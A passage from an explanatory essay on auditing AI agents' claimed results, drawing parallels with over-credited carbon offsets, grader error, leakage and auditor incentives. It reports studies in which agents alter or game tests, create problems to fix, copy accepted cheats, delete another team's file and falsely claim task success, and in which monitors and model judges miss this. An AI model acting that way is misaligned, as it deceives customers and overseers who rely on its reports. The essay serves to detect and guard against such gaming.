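A vendor measuring an agent's effect on a support desk could compare the number of unresolved tickets with last month's figure, the same month last year, another team's figure, or a forecast. If each baseline is unbiased but typically wrong by 50 tickets, the highest of the four will be about 50 too high on average. A vendor that picks the highest after seeing the data will tend to report a real reduction of 100 tickets as 150. The same bias arises when a vendor tests its agent against several rival products and publishes only the comparison with the weakest.

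The timing of a purchase can also inflate an agent's measured results. Suppose a support desk averages 700 unresolved tickets a month, with random variation, and the manager brings in an agent after a bad month with 900. The next month's figure will probably be close to 700 even if the agent does nothing, in which case a before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect by about 200 tickets. A vendor could get the same advantage by offering its agent for a queue that a new website is about to shorten.

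The closest parallel to the waste gases is an agent that creates the problems it solves. A coding agent credited for each bug it fixes might write careless code and then repair it, or a support agent might give incomplete answers that lead customers to open new tickets. Researchers have measured how often agents fool graders, but there is much less evidence on how often agents create problems and then solve them.

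A company can guard against it by counting the problems that remain instead of those the agent solved. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 customers to the agent and 1,000 to its staff. The staff's customers open 100 tickets and the staff resolve 80. The agent's customers open 150 and the agent resolves 130. The agent has resolved 50 more tickets, but both groups still have 20 open, so it hasn't reduced the backlog. The company has to assign customers, not tickets, because otherwise the extra tickets could end up in both groups. For a coding agent, a simpler rule is to pay only for fixing bugs that existed before it started.

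### Trying again until the grader makes a mistake

Agents can attempt a task many times at little cost, which makes an imperfect grader less reliable. If a grader wrongly passes 5 percent of bad solutions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an agent gets at least one pass on a task it cannot solve is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after *n* attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
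| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

Suppose an agent can solve 60 of 100 tasks. With one attempt at each of the other 40, it gets about 2 false passes and reports 62 successes. With 20 attempts at each, it gets about 26 false passes and reports 86 successes, an over-crediting ratio of 1.4.

The real risk may be lower if the grader's mistakes depend on the task, for instance because someone forgot to write a test. The same bad solution will then pass every time or never, so repeating it makes no difference. The risk may be higher if the agent sees why each attempt failed, because it can then search for the grader's weakness, which works better than waiting for a lucky pass.

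Retrying can be legitimate, since programmers also run their tests many times before the code works. The customer should ask for a record of every attempt and treat a pass after many failures as a reason to check further. A grader that wrongly passes 5 percent of failed attempts would, on average, pass one attempt in 20 by an agent that cannot solve the task.

A second grader can do the further check. If it also has a 5 percent error rate and makes different mistakes, the chance of a false pass after 20 attempts falls from 64 percent to about 3 percent. The agent must get only one try at the second grader and no feedback from it, or it could keep trying until that grader also passes bad work by mistake.

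### How often agents cheat

An agent may also pass a test by altering it or by writing code that recognizes it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that no agent could pass honestly. One task called for a function that counts certain integers. The correct count for one range was 2, but the altered test required 3. In another version of the benchmark, two tests required different answers for the same input.

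The researchers told the agents to stop and report any flawed tests, and not to write code just to pass them. Any pass broke these instructions, so no judge had to interpret the agent's behaviour. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, when the researchers altered one answer per task, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of shorter, self-contained problems with one altered answer.

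Some agents edited the tests, while others got around them without editing them. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so the object satisfied two tests that required different values.

An agent might reasonably think that a single odd test shows what the customer really wants. That excuse is weaker when the instructions tell it to stop, and weaker still when two tests contradict each other. These rates apply only to tasks with no honest solution. If 5 in 100 ordinary tasks had contradictory tests, and an agent cheated on 54 percent of those, about 3 in 100 results would be false.

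Zhong and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce cheating:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero | Agents did worse on ordinary tasks |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Agents could still write code to fit the tests |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems | On SWE-bench tasks, it fell only from 66% to 54% |
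| Let agents stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Average success on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 80% |

The option to stop is also useful in contracts. A vendor that earns nothing when its agent correctly reports that a task is impossible has little reason to offer that option. A customer could pay a small fee for each such report after confirming it.

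Reading the logs afterwards was less reliable than protecting the tests. Models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. One agent did the opposite of what the task required and called it "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation.

These models are now more than a year old, and the best recent ones cheat much less on a different test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and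 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in the ranking mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 4 and 60 percent. Gray Swan also counts actions other than attempts to fool a grader. In one of its scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. An auditor therefore can't convert these rates directly into over-crediting ratios.

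A study of cybersecurity tasks, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), does allow that conversion. The 22 models tested passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so the over-crediting ratio was about 1.6. For some models it was as high as 5. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to.

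Even these figures may be too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating rates as minimums because the model that reads its logs may miss some cases. There is less evidence from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents reported by users, including 45 of altered tests and 87 of faked metrics. Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them because we don't know how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

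Agents may also look for the scoring rules, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

The best protection is to run the grader somewhere the agent cannot write to and to keep at least some of the tests hidden. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code. Simple protections cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. They did not reduce success on the tasks. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a customer should test the protections on work as difficult as the real job.

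When agents work in teams, the record of each agent's attempts should go to the auditor but not to its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. When agents saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Removing a cheat from the team's shared files therefore matters as much as rejecting it.

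### What an outside baseline fixes, and what it doesn't

Under Verra's 2023 rules, known as VM0048, developers no longer choose their own baselines. Data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits calculate them, starting from average annual deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because developers can no longer choose a convenient reference area.

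But VM0048 still relies on a forecast, which assumes that the causes of deforestation will stay the same. A new road, a drought or a change of government can alter them. In jurisdictions that had no crediting scheme, actual deforestation has differed from forecasts by as much as 100 percent. Much smaller errors matter too, because any error in the baseline becomes a proportionally larger error in the credited result.

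The rules also don't stop jurisdictions from enrolling just before deforestation falls. People who expect their area to enrol might clear more forest beforehand to raise the historical average, much as the chemical plants raised their output of waste. Each project's share of the expected loss also still depends on a spatial model.

Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after comparing each project with similar forests. The main objection is that developers would not know in advance how many credits they could earn, making it harder to raise money. The researchers reply that buyers can spread the risk over several projects, and that credits would not arrive any later because developers already have to wait for measurements of their own forests.

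Agent vendors face the same uncertainty if payment depends on a holdout. The vendor and the buyer can still agree on the method before they know the result. For example, the contract could have an auditor randomly assign a tenth of the buyer's customers to human staff and compare the share of customers in each group whose problem is still open after a week. It should specify the start date and which customers are eligible, so the vendor can't wait for a bad month or leave out a difficult queue. It should also name a fallback in case the holdout fails, so the two sides don't have to choose a new method after seeing the data.

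If the company can't run a holdout and has several reasonable baselines, it can agree to use their average. The average of four unbiased estimates with independent errors is also unbiased, and its typical error is half that of a single estimate. Choosing the lowest estimate would protect the company from overpaying, but on average it would underpay the vendor by as much as choosing the highest would overpay it.

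## Look for harm or work moved elsewhere

Even when nobody has inflated the baseline, leakage can make a credited result too large. In activity leakage, the people a project stops carry on somewhere else, like the loggers who moved to the next valley. In market leakage, people with no connection to the project respond to its effect on prices. For example, when a project takes timber off the market, the price rises and forest owners in another region or country cut more.

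A developer can at least look for activity leakage, because it usually knows who used to cut the trees. Market leakage may happen in any of thousands of forests, and nobody can tell which trees were cut because of the project and which the owners would have cut anyway.

### How much forest leakage the deductions missed

Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding carbon leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, compared published estimates of market leakage with the deductions that carbon projects make. They describe a widely used formula, which in its simplest case comes down to:

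leakage = *e* / (*e* + *d*)

*e* is the percentage by which other suppliers increase their output when the price rises by 1 percent, and *d* is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases. This version assumes that the project is small, that other timber is a perfect substitute, and that cutting it releases as much carbon as cutting the project's timber would. If *e* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.4, leakage is two thirds. Of every 900 cubic metres of timber the project withholds, other suppliers provide 600 and buyers do without 300.

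For projects that stop timber harvests in developed countries, most estimates of leakage are at least 70 percent. Estimates for forest cleared for farming in Brazil range from almost nothing to nearly everything the programme achieved. Filewod and McCarney then drew a small random sample of projects, five or ten for each methodology, and found much lower deductions at most of them:

| Methodology | Deduction the rules allow | Typical deduction in the sample |
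|---|---|---|
| Verra VM0007 | 20–70% | 0% |
| Verra VM0009 | 10–70% | 0% |
| Verra VM0006 | 20–70% | 20% |
| California's forest programme | 20% | 20% |
| American Carbon Registry (ACR), improved forest management | 10–40% | 40% |

The zeros are below the permitted range because a project that reports no market leakage deducts nothing. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since some apply to timber and others to all credits, but the gap can cause substantial over-crediting. If leakage is actually 70 percent and the developer deducts 20 percent, it earns credit for 80 tonnes out of every 100 when it should earn credit for 30, an over-crediting ratio of 2.7.

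One reason for the gap is that a good estimate needs an expensive model of the whole market. The rules also generally ignore leakage across national borders. One developer used this to exclude 87 percent of the timber its project had withheld, because that share would have been exported. Developers gain from choosing the lowest deduction they can defend, and auditors have little outside information to challenge them with.

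For a project in British Columbia, the full version of the formula gave leakage of about 69 percent, while the developer had recently deducted about 11 percent. The formula is not precise, and its result ranged from 58 to 78 percent when Filewod and McCarney varied the two price responses by 25 percent. Even 58 percent is about five times what the developer deducted.

California's programme also has a problem with when leakage is deducted. According to Romm and colleagues, most of its improved forest management projects claim a large cut in harvesting in the first year but spread the deduction for leakage over 100 years. They report that leakage errors inflated the programme's credits by a factor of two to five.

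Newer research suggests that some of the high estimates were too high. Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025), in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, modelled the timber market and tracked carbon as well as harvests. Expected price rises may lead owners elsewhere to manage their forests better as well as to cut more, so changes in carbon can differ from changes in harvests. Krapfl used the study's data in *New research on forest carbon leakage supports ACR's approach* to calculate average leakage of 29.6 percent for American projects that delay harvests and −0.8 percent for those that stop them permanently. The negative figure means that forests elsewhere stored slightly more carbon. Krapfl is director of forestry at ACR, a registry that now deducts 30 percent, so this reading suits the registry.

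The model and the simple formula also differ on how scale affects leakage. In the formula, a small project has proportionally more leakage because it hardly affects the price. In the model, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought*, leakage is higher where many projects already exist. Daigneault and colleagues studied changes in timber harvesting, so their results don't establish how much leakage occurs when a REDD+ project keeps out farmers. But they show that a deduction based on timber volumes alone can be too high or too low.

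### When displaced clearing reaches the comparison area

Leakage can also distort the baseline, as Swinfield and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the project forest and the comparison forest would each have lost 100 hectares. The project turns away loggers who would have cleared 30 hectares, and they clear 30 hectares of the comparison forest instead. The evaluator sees a loss of 70 hectares in the project forest and 130 in the comparison forest, and credits the project with saving 60. But the two forests lost 200 hectares in total, the same as they would have without the project.

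An evaluator who knew about the 30 displaced hectares and subtracted them once would still credit the project with saving 30 hectares. The evaluator has to subtract them twice, because the displaced clearing lowers the project's measured loss and also raises the baseline.

Evaluators can reduce this error by choosing comparison land that is spread across the country and not near the project. If only 3 of the 30 hectares fell in the comparison sample, the estimate would be 33 instead of 60, and a single deduction would be nearly right. This works less well when timber prices rise, because higher prices can affect every forest in the country.

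### The same error in two support queues

Suppose a company has two queues of 1,000 tickets, and its staff would resolve 700 in each. It puts an agent in charge of one. The agent passes its 100 hardest tickets to the staff on the other queue, who resolve 20 of them. The extra work takes time, so the staff resolve 30 fewer of their own tickets.

| | Agent's queue | Human queue | Total resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
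| No agent | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 1,400 |
| Agent, with tickets counted where they ended up | 700 of 900 (78%) | 690 of 1,100 (63%) | 1,390 |
| Agent, with tickets counted where they started | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 1,390 |

When tickets are counted where they ended up, the agent's resolution rate appears 15 percentage points higher, which would mean about 135 extra resolutions on its 900 tickets. But the company resolved 10 fewer tickets than it would have without the agent.

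An auditor using a random holdout should keep each ticket in its original group, but this removes only part of the error. The agent still appears to lead by 5 points, or 50 tickets, because the human queue's results are no longer what the staff would achieve without the agent. To find the loss of 10 tickets, the auditor has to compare the total for both queues with the total for a pair of queues the agent can't affect, perhaps at another site.

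The agent may have been right to transfer tickets it couldn't handle. If the staff had had more spare time and lost only 10 of their own tickets, the total would have risen to 1,410. An auditor therefore shouldn't subtract every transferred ticket as a failure.

### Work that moves to reviewers and colleagues

A patch can take up other people's time even if it breaks nothing, because someone has to read it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) measured this extra work after GitHub launched an early version of its Copilot coding assistant in June 2021. They compared Microsoft's open-source projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with those in languages it didn't, for a year before and after the launch.

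The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more code changes but made 19 percent fewer changes of their own. The least active contributors made 43.5 percent more. Counting only that increase as Copilot's effect would leave out the drop in the most active contributors' output. Total output still rose at the project level, but the number of changes doesn't measure their usefulness. This version of Copilot suggested code as people typed, so the percentages may not apply to agents that write whole patches.

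AI meant to help reviewers can also add to their work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), three of the same researchers followed 689 maintainers who started using GitHub's AI reviewer and 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and about 14 percent more comments on each. This resembles market leakage, because contributors may submit more when they expect quick feedback.

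That study has weaknesses. Maintainers decided when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period. In one robustness check, an estimate of 0.216 is labelled highly significant, which can't be right because its standard error is 0.234. The extra submissions from people faded after the first month, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

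More direct evidence comes from changes that maintainers labelled "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 62 pull requests with such labels opened in January 2026 and 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them accounted for about 42 percent of the total. The search misses projects that reject bad changes without labelling them, and some of the increase may reflect more maintainers using the label. These data show that the problem is severe in a few projects, but not how common it is.

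Colleagues inside companies report similar extra work. In a survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55 percent of 299 respondents said they handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's question about time saved by coding agents covered only the respondent's own use, so it left out these hours. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9 percent, described AI as moving work to the recipient. Both results depend on people's impressions, and some respondents may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work.

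AI-written changes may also take longer to get through review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Their own survey of 239 practitioners suggests a remedy, since reviewers were willing to consider AI-written changes that came with a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for them.

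A small increase in reviewing can cause a long delay, a problem that *Queue & AI* (2026) models for workflows where AI speeds up the first draft. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from submission to decision is:

time = 1 / (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day)

A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8 takes half a day on average to return each one. If submissions rise by 10 percent to 8.8 a day, the average rises by two thirds, to 0.83 days. Everyone's changes take longer to come back, including those written without AI. An auditor who adds up only the minutes spent reviewing will miss this delay.

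The evidence that work moves to reviewers and colleagues is fairly good, but it doesn't show how often the extra work exceeds the time saved. A company has to measure that for its own agent.

### Penalizing side effects during training

Researchers have tried to make agents avoid side effects in the first place. An agent rewarded only for its task may damage things the reward leaves out, so a designer can subtract a penalty for changing them:

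score = task reward − *β* × distance between the current state and the baseline state

The number *β* sets the weight of the penalty. The designer also has to choose the baseline, as an auditor does. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The first baseline was the starting state, the world before the agent acted. Under this baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for changes that other people make. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. The agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish away, because the diner would change the starting state by eating it.

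An inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. An agent penalized for deviating from this baseline lets the diner eat, but it may also undo its own useful work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Once the agent has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

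The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had proposed, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But damage from earlier actions becomes part of the baseline, so an agent that has left a door open has no reason to close it. The penalty also misses delayed harm unless the designer simulates what happens after each action.

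Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later applied a related penalty in SafeLife, a more complex simulated world. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but they still needed a do-nothing baseline to stop agents from interfering with other people's actions. A program can calculate what would have happened without the agent in these simulations, but a company usually has to estimate it.

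The choice of comparison also matters on a support desk. If a company penalizes its agent for any growth in the human queue since launch, it blames the agent for a busy season and encourages it to keep hard tickets that people should handle. Comparing the queue with similar queues that have no agent would correct for the season.

### Drawing the boundary and deciding where to stop

An auditor can look for leakage in four steps:

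1. **Draw the boundary before the agent starts.** Follow a typical piece of work from the first request to its final use. Include everyone who receives work from the agent or shares staff with a team that does.
2. **List who could bear a cost.** For a support agent, this might be telephone staff, the team that takes difficult cases, and customers who have to write again. For a coding agent, it might be reviewers and the engineers on call when software fails. Name a record that would show each cost, such as call logs or review hours.
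3. **Measure totals across the boundary.** Count all the problems still open and all the hours people worked, including hours spent checking the agent's output. A team's success rate can rise just because it passed on its failures.
4. **Assign whole teams or queues when cases affect one another.** If the same staff handle tickets from both groups, work can move between the groups and spoil the comparison. Separate offices, each with its own staff, are safer.

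Assigning whole teams makes the result less precise, because tickets handled by the same team tend to turn out alike. With *m* tickets per team, the number of tickets needed for the same precision rises by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between teams. Suppose a company has 20 teams with 500 tickets each and *ρ* is 0.02. The factor is about 11, so the 10,000 tickets are only as informative as about 910 independent ones. A company with two or three teams may be unable to detect a modest effect this way without running the trial for longer or swapping the agent between teams.

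The auditor can also measure spillover by looking at work the agent doesn't handle. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, estimated effects separately for chats the AI was eligible to handle and chats it wasn't. For the ineligible chats, it tracked duration, customer ratings and how often customers had to try again. In the two-queue example, this comparison would reveal the 30 tickets the staff lost.

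An audit can't capture every effect, since a customer who gives up on the company and asks a friend for help leaves no record in any ticket system. An auditor can reasonably stop widening the audit's boundary when the largest plausible harm or extra work outside it would no longer change the decision. Suppose an agent saves 200 staff hours a month and its fee equals the cost of 120 of them, for a net gain of 80 hours. If another department receives 60 transferred cases a month that could take at most 15 minutes each, the extra work is no more than 15 hours, and the company can leave it out. If each case could take two hours, the extra work could reach 120 hours and turn the gain into a loss, so the auditor should measure it.

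When leakage from a forest project is large enough to matter but too hard to measure, Filewod and McCarney advise deducting the highest plausible amount and letting the developer prove that a lower figure is right. This could be unfair to a project with almost no leakage, such as those in Daigneault and colleagues' model, because proving this requires modeling the timber market. An agent's vendor has an easier task if the customer keeps good records, because the vendor could time a random sample of the transferred cases and replace the assumed two hours with the measured average.

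## Choose, pay and check the verifier

Carbon projects have needed an outside auditor's approval since the first offset schemes, so auditors approved the inflated forest credits described earlier. Many of those auditors may have done exactly what the registry asked. An agent's customer can make the same mistake as the registry by asking an honest verifier to check the wrong thing.

### Following the rules and getting the right answer

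Verra says the auditor's job is to determine whether a project has credibly followed the rules. According to REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, the trade association for carbon auditors takes a similar view, saying that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry.

Under that division of labour, an auditor can do the job correctly and still approve a worthless credit. Suppose the rules let a developer use a reference area that is up to 20 percent easier to reach than the project, and the developer picks one at the limit. The auditor confirms the travel times, maps and arithmetic and approves the baseline, even though the project may have saved nothing.

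A contract for an agent can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 support conversations, the agent got credit for 800 resolutions because the contract counted silent customers as satisfied, but only 650 customers had their problem solved. An auditor who checks the invoice against the contract should approve 800, while one who contacts the silent customers should report 650. The company needs the first number to settle this month's bill and the second to see that the contract needs changing.

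Sellers of carbon credits have often told buyers that auditors do more than check projects against the rules. REDD-Monitor quotes the claim that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real and permanent". In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, an interview from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, former US environmental official Cynthia Giles says that Verra itself has criticized auditors for missing problems outside the methodology's requirements. Auditors who are expected to check against the rules but are also criticized for missing problems outside them can't be sure what they are supposed to catch.

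### What 95 inflated projects can show

Giles and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, blame the way developers hire auditors. In 2025 they examined 95 Verra forest protection, rice growing and cookstove projects that Verra or published research had already identified as seriously over-credited. These projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had carried out at least one.

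Giles and Coglianese conclude that the problem goes beyond a few careless firms, because developers choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor that rejects many credits risks losing the next job. They also cite self-serving bias, the tendency to read evidence in favour of one's own side without noticing. In laboratory experiments, people who were only asked to imagine auditing for the seller leaned towards the seller's view. When auditors in one experiment had to explain their reasoning to a panel, their bias got worse.

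Verra replied that the researchers had picked projects they already knew were bad. It blamed the cookstove cases on alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive. It said it had suspended four auditors involved in 37 rice projects and had replaced its old forest rules. It also said that only four auditors were responsible for most of the validations with problems, and that the 95 projects were less than 4 percent of all validated projects. On developers paying their auditors, Verra asked, "Who else would?" and said this was normal in other industries.

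In their reply, reprinted by REDD-Monitor, Giles and Coglianese say they used the sample to find out whether the bad audits came from a few firms or many, and never meant it to represent the whole market. They add that developers still choose and pay auditors under the new methodologies, and that Verra's own fees rise with the number of credits.

Both counts can be true, since four auditors could have done most of the bad validations while 17 others each did at least one bad audit. But the counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many audits each firm did overall. If the same four firms also do most of Verra's ordinary work, they may be no worse than the rest. And the 305 audits average about nine for each of the 33 firms, so many firms would probably appear in the sample whatever the cause.

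The sample also can't show how many inflated claims auditors stopped, because a blocked claim never became an over-credited project. It can't separate the effects of biased auditors from those of bad rules either, because an auditor with no stake in the outcome would also have approved an inflated baseline if the methodology allowed it. Verra's figure of 4 percent is limited too, because it counts only the projects in this sample, not every over-credited project on the registry.

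### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

A better way to find out whether these incentives matter is to change them for some auditors and not others. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory ordinarily chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, selected at random, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

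1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the other group paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper set of measurements was likely to cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this type, so they weren't competing for the work.
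4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. In that sample, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better firms.

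The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings. Those plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. A company that adopts only the back-checks shouldn't expect false reports to fall by 80 percent.

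The results of the Gujarat experiment may not fully carry over to forest credits. A second person can measure a chimney's actual emissions, but someone who rechecks a forest baseline using the same rules and the same unsuitable reference area will get the same inflated answer. Developers had mostly measured their own forests correctly, so more accurate measurements alone would have changed very little. Independent auditors might have been stricter about whether a reference area resembled the project, but the experiment didn't test judgements like that.

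Many of an agent's results are closer to the chimney, because a second person can check them directly. For example, they can look in the payment system to see whether a refund was made. If a verifier wrongly approves a share *p* of the jobs it passes, the chance that *n* random back-checks of those jobs find at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent for 5 back-checks and 88 percent for 20. Estimating the error rate takes more back-checks, and even 100 leave a margin of about 6 percentage points either way.

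The company should back-check some rejected jobs too. If it penalizes only false approvals, the verifier can protect its pay by rejecting anything doubtful, and the vendor will lose money it has earned.

### Why a model judge can miss a false success

A company can have a language model read every transcript for far less than a human auditor would charge. But a model that reads only the conversation may accept the agent's claims for the same reasons a customer would.

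*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service test. The agent failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and the sorting matched human labels in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failures on airline tasks and about 48 percent on retail tasks. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

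Those percentages are higher than the share of payments that would go to false claims, because the agents usually succeeded. If every successful run ended in a claim of success, about 11 or 12 percent of all completion claims on the airline and retail tasks were false. Paying for every claim would give an over-crediting ratio of about 1.13.

Advani then asked five models to judge whether the agent had finished the task, and scored their answers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.64, even with a checklist or the full specification of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when it couldn't see the agent's closing message.

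The judges seemed to treat confident language as evidence of success. Among agents that had failed, they rated those that announced success as much more likely to have finished than those that admitted failure. A vendor that trained its agent to score well with such a judge would be teaching it to claim success even when it had failed.

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, without a language model, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data. Advani reports that if a company sent the most suspicious 10 percent of runs to a person, a classifier would catch 72 percent of false successes and the best judge only 13 percent.

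That last comparison exaggerates the difference. The published precision figures imply that about 7 percent of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of all runs can't catch much more than a fifth of them, however good the judge is. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, then flagging a tenth of the classifier's sample would catch about 20 percent of false successes at the judge's AUROC of 0.64 and about 45 percent at the classifier's 0.83, still more than twice as many. The classifier's reported 72 percent probably comes from an easier test, in which it had already seen other runs of the same tasks.

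The classifiers also have practical limits. Half the runs flagged at the 10 percent level were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a simple version scored between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, between a fifth and a quarter of the verdicts changed, for both classifiers and judges. A vendor that knows which phrases raise suspicion could train its agent to avoid them.

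Advani also studied AppWorld, a test in which coding agents use simulated personal apps and record whether they succeeded. Agents had claimed success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failures with such a record. The model judges scored at most 0.54 and the classifiers up to 0.95, but these scores mean something different from the earlier ones because every run in this comparison had failed. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure would score only 0.5. The 0.95 appears to measure how well a classifier separates false claims of success from admissions of failure, which anyone could do by reading the agent's record.

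Only 3 percent of failures on tau2-bench's telecom tasks were false successes. The simulated customer can check the state of the phone or account, so an agent can't just claim that the problem is fixed. This suggests letting someone other than the agent check the result. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from 15 false successes on one type of task, and Advani doesn't treat the difference as proof of cause.

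### Comparing judges with checks of the record

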